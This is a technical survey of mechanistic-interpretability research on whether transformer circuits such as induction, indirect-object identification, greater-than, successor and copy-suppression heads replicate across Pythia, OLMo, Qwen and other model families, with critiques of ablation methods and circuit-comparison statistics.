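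Individual heads changed roles during training even though the algorithm stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, when other heads took its place. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (the correlation was 0.72 for IOI), apparently because more heads share each role. The algorithm differed between models in one way, which was that Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads and the larger models did. Pythia-70M never learned IOI.

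A second study seems to contradict this one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran IOI on the same three models as before. He chose groups of heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with the average over 500 prompts. The numbers are percentage-point changes in how often the right name is the top prediction:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
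|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five heads that favour the right name ("name-mover") | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that favour the wrong name ("S-inhibition") | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that each model solves the task with a different type of head. But the labels in the table describe only a head's attention, which its QK circuit determines. A head that attends to "Mary" may raise or lower the logit of "Mary", depending on its OV circuit. Xu's selection doesn't check what the heads copy, as Tigges and colleagues did for their name-movers.

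The S-inhibition row has the same problem. Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads act through the name-movers' queries, but Xu describes the heads in OLMo as lowering the logit of the wrong name, which is what copy-suppression heads do. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help with IOI in this way, so the 33-point loss in Pythia 1B may come from heads that their analysis already includes.

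Xu's name-mover result for Pythia is also compatible with theirs. They measured each head's direct effect on the logits, while Xu removed the heads and let the rest of the model respond, so backup heads could compensate. Removing random heads in the same layers also raised accuracy, by 2.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point gain is barely distinguishable from noise. When Xu removed both groups in Pythia, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the average logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

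The 82-point loss from removing previous-token heads is harder to dismiss as general damage to the model, because removing the same heads leaves its accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged. In GPT-2, these heads feed the induction heads, but removing the three strongest induction heads in Pythia causes a loss of only one point. The signal could go through weaker induction heads, since Pythia 1B has 11 heads that give the right token at least 10 times the attention it would get under a uniform distribution. Tracing the route would require path patching, which Xu did not do.

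Accuracy is also a misleading measure for OLMoE. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of them some other token, such as a function word, ranks above both names. Removing its previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, perhaps only by weakening those other tokens. Removing the S-inhibition heads barely changes accuracy but cuts the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter a great deal to the choice between the names.

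Xu also states that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters can't do IOI, reporting 13% accuracy. That figure seems to come from the model in his spectral study, which has GPT-2's design but was retrained on other web text. Wang and colleagues showed that OpenAI's original GPT-2 small does the task. If the 13% figure is from the retrained model, whether a model of this design can do IOI depends on its training.

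Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that different prompt templates produced systematically different circuits in all three models. A name-mover head could also keep its role while carrying different internal signals from one template to the next. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh's counts show that one group of heads in layer 0 is essential for IOI, but they don't identify any of the roles.

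### Copy suppression

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. In GPT-2 small, these heads reduce performance on IOI because they act after the name-movers have made "Mary" the leading prediction.

To decide whether a head in Pythia does this, Tigges and colleagues used a score from the original GPT-2 study. They first measure how much the model's predictions on ordinary text change when they replace the head's output with its average ($D_{\text{MA}}$). Then they keep only the part of the output that lowers the logits of attended tokens, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model rates most likely to come next, and measure the change again ($D_{\text{CSPA}}$). The score is

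$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

The score equals 1 if copy suppression explains everything a head does. Tigges and colleagues accepted heads that scored above 0.1, so a head could qualify even if most of its effect on ordinary text came from something else.

In Pythia, these heads help with IOI instead of hurting. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already strong predictions when the heads act, so the heads suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

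Suppose a head lowers each name's logit by five times the attention it gives that name. If earlier heads strongly favor "Mary", the logits might be 12 for "Mary" and 7 for "John". The head attends mostly to "Mary" (0.7, against 0.1 for "John") and reduces the lead of "Mary" from 5 to 2. If the logits are 10 and 9, the head may attend more to the two occurrences of "John" (0.6 in total, against 0.2 for "Mary") and increase the lead from 1 to 3. The QK and OV circuits are the same in both cases, but the head hurts performance on the task in the first and helps in the second. Someone looking for "heads that hurt IOI" in a new model could therefore overlook copy suppression.

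### Greater-than

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Attention heads bring the start year to the last position, and MLPs in the later layers raise the logits of larger numbers.

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models learn the greater-than task soon after induction heads appear, at roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Induction heads and successor heads both contribute to this ability. Of the four tasks in the study, greater-than had the strongest correlation between model size and circuit size (0.9).

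Xu tested the attention step in the three models, all of which get 99.6% of the prompts right. He removed the five heads that attend most from the last position to the "32":

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin of valid over invalid years | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −68.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Change in margin | not given | −1.98 | −2.33 |

In OLMo, the heads contribute two fifths of the margin, but the rest is enough for the model to answer correctly, so their effect shows up in the margin and not in accuracy.

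The three models also seem to rely partly on induction heads to fetch the start year, which Xu doesn't discuss. The prompt ends in "17", which occurred earlier followed by "32", and an induction head would attend to that "32". All three of OLMo's induction heads are among its five greater-than heads, as are two of OLMoE's four and one of Pythia's three. Xu didn't remove any MLPs, so his experiment doesn't test whether the comparison itself works as in GPT-2.

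Xu reports that OLMoE relies mainly on previous-token heads for this task, because removing the eight previous-token heads lowers accuracy by 6.0 points and removing the five greater-than heads lowers it by 4.6. The difference is 7 of the 500 prompts. The logit margin falls slightly more when the greater-than heads are removed (2.33) than when the previous-token heads are (2.21).

### Successor heads

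Successor heads make a model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "4" after "3". Gould and colleagues, who first described these heads, found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. Few other components were identified in several model families when they were first described.

Their defining property is in the OV circuit, and one can test it from the weights. Tigges and colleagues compute

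$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP. Each row of $M$ shows which tokens the head would promote if it attended to a given token. The score is the share of items, such as numbers, days and months, for which the right successor gets a higher value than every other item on the list. In Pythia, with its parallel blocks, the formula captures the first MLP's output exactly, apart from normalisation. Successor heads appeared at about the same point in training across model sizes. In Pythia-160M, head 9 of layer 5 lost the behaviour late in training just as head 0 of layer 11 took it up.

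Xu's test of the same idea gives confusing results because it selects heads by attention alone, choosing those that attend from the last item to itself. In Pythia 1B, the top-ranked head is actually the model's strongest previous-token head, with 91% of its attention on the preceding token and 7% on the current one. In OLMo, all five selected heads are in layer 0. Removing them lowers the score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowers it by 58 on average. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads has little effect, while removing the previous-token heads lowers the score by 58 points. These results don't show whether OLMo or OLMoE has successor heads, since Xu did not examine what the OV circuits do.

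A 2024 study by Lan and colleagues found shared sub-circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months in both GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. Circuits for one kind of sequence partly worked for the others.

### Factual recall

Meng and colleagues (2022) restored activations in a corrupted run of GPT-2 XL to find where the model retrieves a fact, such as the location of a landmark. The most important components were middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name.

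None of the studies above repeats this experiment in a newer model family. Venkatesh's ablations in Pythia and Qwen2.5 leave the MLPs intact and instead measure how many attention heads must be removed to break recall. He found that a layer-0 attention group is decisive in the larger Qwen models, but this neither confirms nor contradicts the GPT-2 account, since recall could require both attention to the subject and retrieval by an MLP.

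A model's training data may also affect how it stores facts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of OLMo and GPT-J by Merullo and colleagues, which found that simple linear representations of a relation form only when its subjects and objects occur together often enough in the training text. Two models with the same architecture could therefore recall the same fact differently.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

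The comparisons above raise the question of how different two circuits must be to count as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this within single models, using five Pythia models and one task, copying the token that followed an earlier sequence. Within each model, they varied only how common the tokens are in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled tokens at their natural rates. With three independent samples of prompts for each model and condition, they obtained 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

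They extracted the circuits with ACDC. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

| Model | Same band, different prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

If two circuits in the largest model have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 56. So nearly half of a circuit's connections changed when the researchers drew new prompts of the same kind. Changing token frequency increased this change only slightly, although the difference was statistically reliable in every model.

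The transfer test asks whether the structural differences matter. It runs each circuit on prompts from the other bands, with every connection outside the circuit corrupted. A sharper version starts with the core, the connections found in all five conditions, and adds the connections found only in band $b$. If these are specialised, they should help mostly on band $b$. With $\Delta_b$ for the gain in accuracy on band $b$ and $\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}$ for the average gain on the other conditions, the transfer efficiency is

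$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_b}$$

An efficiency of 100% means that the additions help equally everywhere, while one near 0% means that they are specialised. The average ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. The band-specific connections achieved 0% accuracy on their own, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three extractions. In models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Almost all the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were in this core.

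A control shows that the method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which one cue requires copying from the prompt and another requires recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the method found differences in both structure and function.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on which connections are kept when testing it. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit can give a measured accuracy up to 85 points higher than keeping only the connections that ACDC selected. The looser method would hide most of the differences between circuits.

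The transfer test has limits that matter for comparisons between models:

- It works within one model. One can run a Pythia circuit on rare and common tokens, but one can't run it inside Qwen.
- It can miss small effects. Depending on the model, it reliably detects only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points of accuracy.
- Each connection counts once for all token positions, and each head or MLP counts as one unit. Different computations at different positions, or in different features of one component, would go unnoticed.
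- The main task is simple copying. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same overall pattern but covered only the structural and transfer tests.

One result also goes slightly against the conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rare tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, while circuits from common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-token circuits. In the agreement task, where rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger, the asymmetry mostly reversed, which supports their explanation.

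The study sets a minimum standard of evidence for comparing families. Finding different heads in OLMo than in Pythia doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because two extractions from the same Pythia model can differ almost as much as extractions made for different kinds of token. The study also doesn't show that different families share a mechanism. Nobody can move a circuit from one model to another, so the nearest substitute is to define roles by function and check, as Tigges and colleagues did, whether heads in those roles affect each other in the same order.

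### What can be credited to architecture?

Few of these comparisons change the architecture alone:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Pythia models of different sizes | size |
| Six 51-million-parameter models in Xu's spectral study | random starting point |
| OLMo 1B and OLMoE | experts, and possibly the mix of training data |
| Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B | training data, tokenizer, block layout, type of MLP, number of heads |

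The six small models had the same architecture and training data, and each learned to retrieve a code mentioned earlier in the text, but each used a different set of heads. In one model, the four critical heads were all in layer 0, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. A second model relied on four heads in its last two layers, but removing the same four layer-0 heads hurt it just as much, so it used both sets. Because a new random seed can change which layers a circuit uses, a layer difference between two model families is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

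Changing the training data doesn't always move a circuit to different heads. Xu tracked the retrained GPT-2 model when its training text switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText, both collections of English web pages. The same five induction heads stayed above his threshold, and no others rose above it. The circuit had already formed before the switch, so this doesn't show what would happen if training started on different data.

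Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads, because removing these heads from OLMoE did the most damage on three of four tasks (greater-than, successor and a task that links names to cities). He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The greater-than result depends on the metric, and on the names-and-cities task, previous-token heads also mattered most in OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. Removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. Xu describes the experiment on these heads as well controlled, but the controls he repeated with ten random seeds don't include them.

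The share of heads that attend mainly to the first token also differs, at 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B. He attributes this difference to training data, but OLMo also has a Llama-style design, so the data alone can't explain it.

The evidence for an architectural effect is strongest for rotary position encoding. Models that use it are expected to perform induction through previous-token heads, and removing those heads stopped induction in all three models. Showing that the encoding is responsible would still require a matched model with GPT-2's position vectors.

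Prompts and tokenizers are easier to control. Xu used only words, numbers and names that are single tokens in all three models, and left out years beginning with 19 because the tokenizers merge their digits. Without such checks, two circuits may differ only because of the extra work needed to join the pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter compared twelve models and found that the depth of this process varies among them.

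### Replications by circuit and family

In the table below, "replicated" means researchers found the same kind of head or a stronger match, and "changed" means a known component plays a different role. "Unclear" means a study exists but doesn't identify the roles, and "untested" means none of the studies above covers the case.

| Circuit | Pythia | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo and OLMoE |
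|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | replicated, including previous-token heads | replicated (heads) | untested | replicated (heads) | replicated (heads) | replicated, including previous-token heads |
| IOI | replicated (algorithm) | untested | untested | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Greater-than | replicated (attention step) | untested | untested | untested | untested | unclear |
| Successor heads | replicated | replicated | untested | untested | untested | unclear |
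| Copy suppression | changed: helps IOI | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Factual recall | unclear | untested | untested | untested | unclear | untested |
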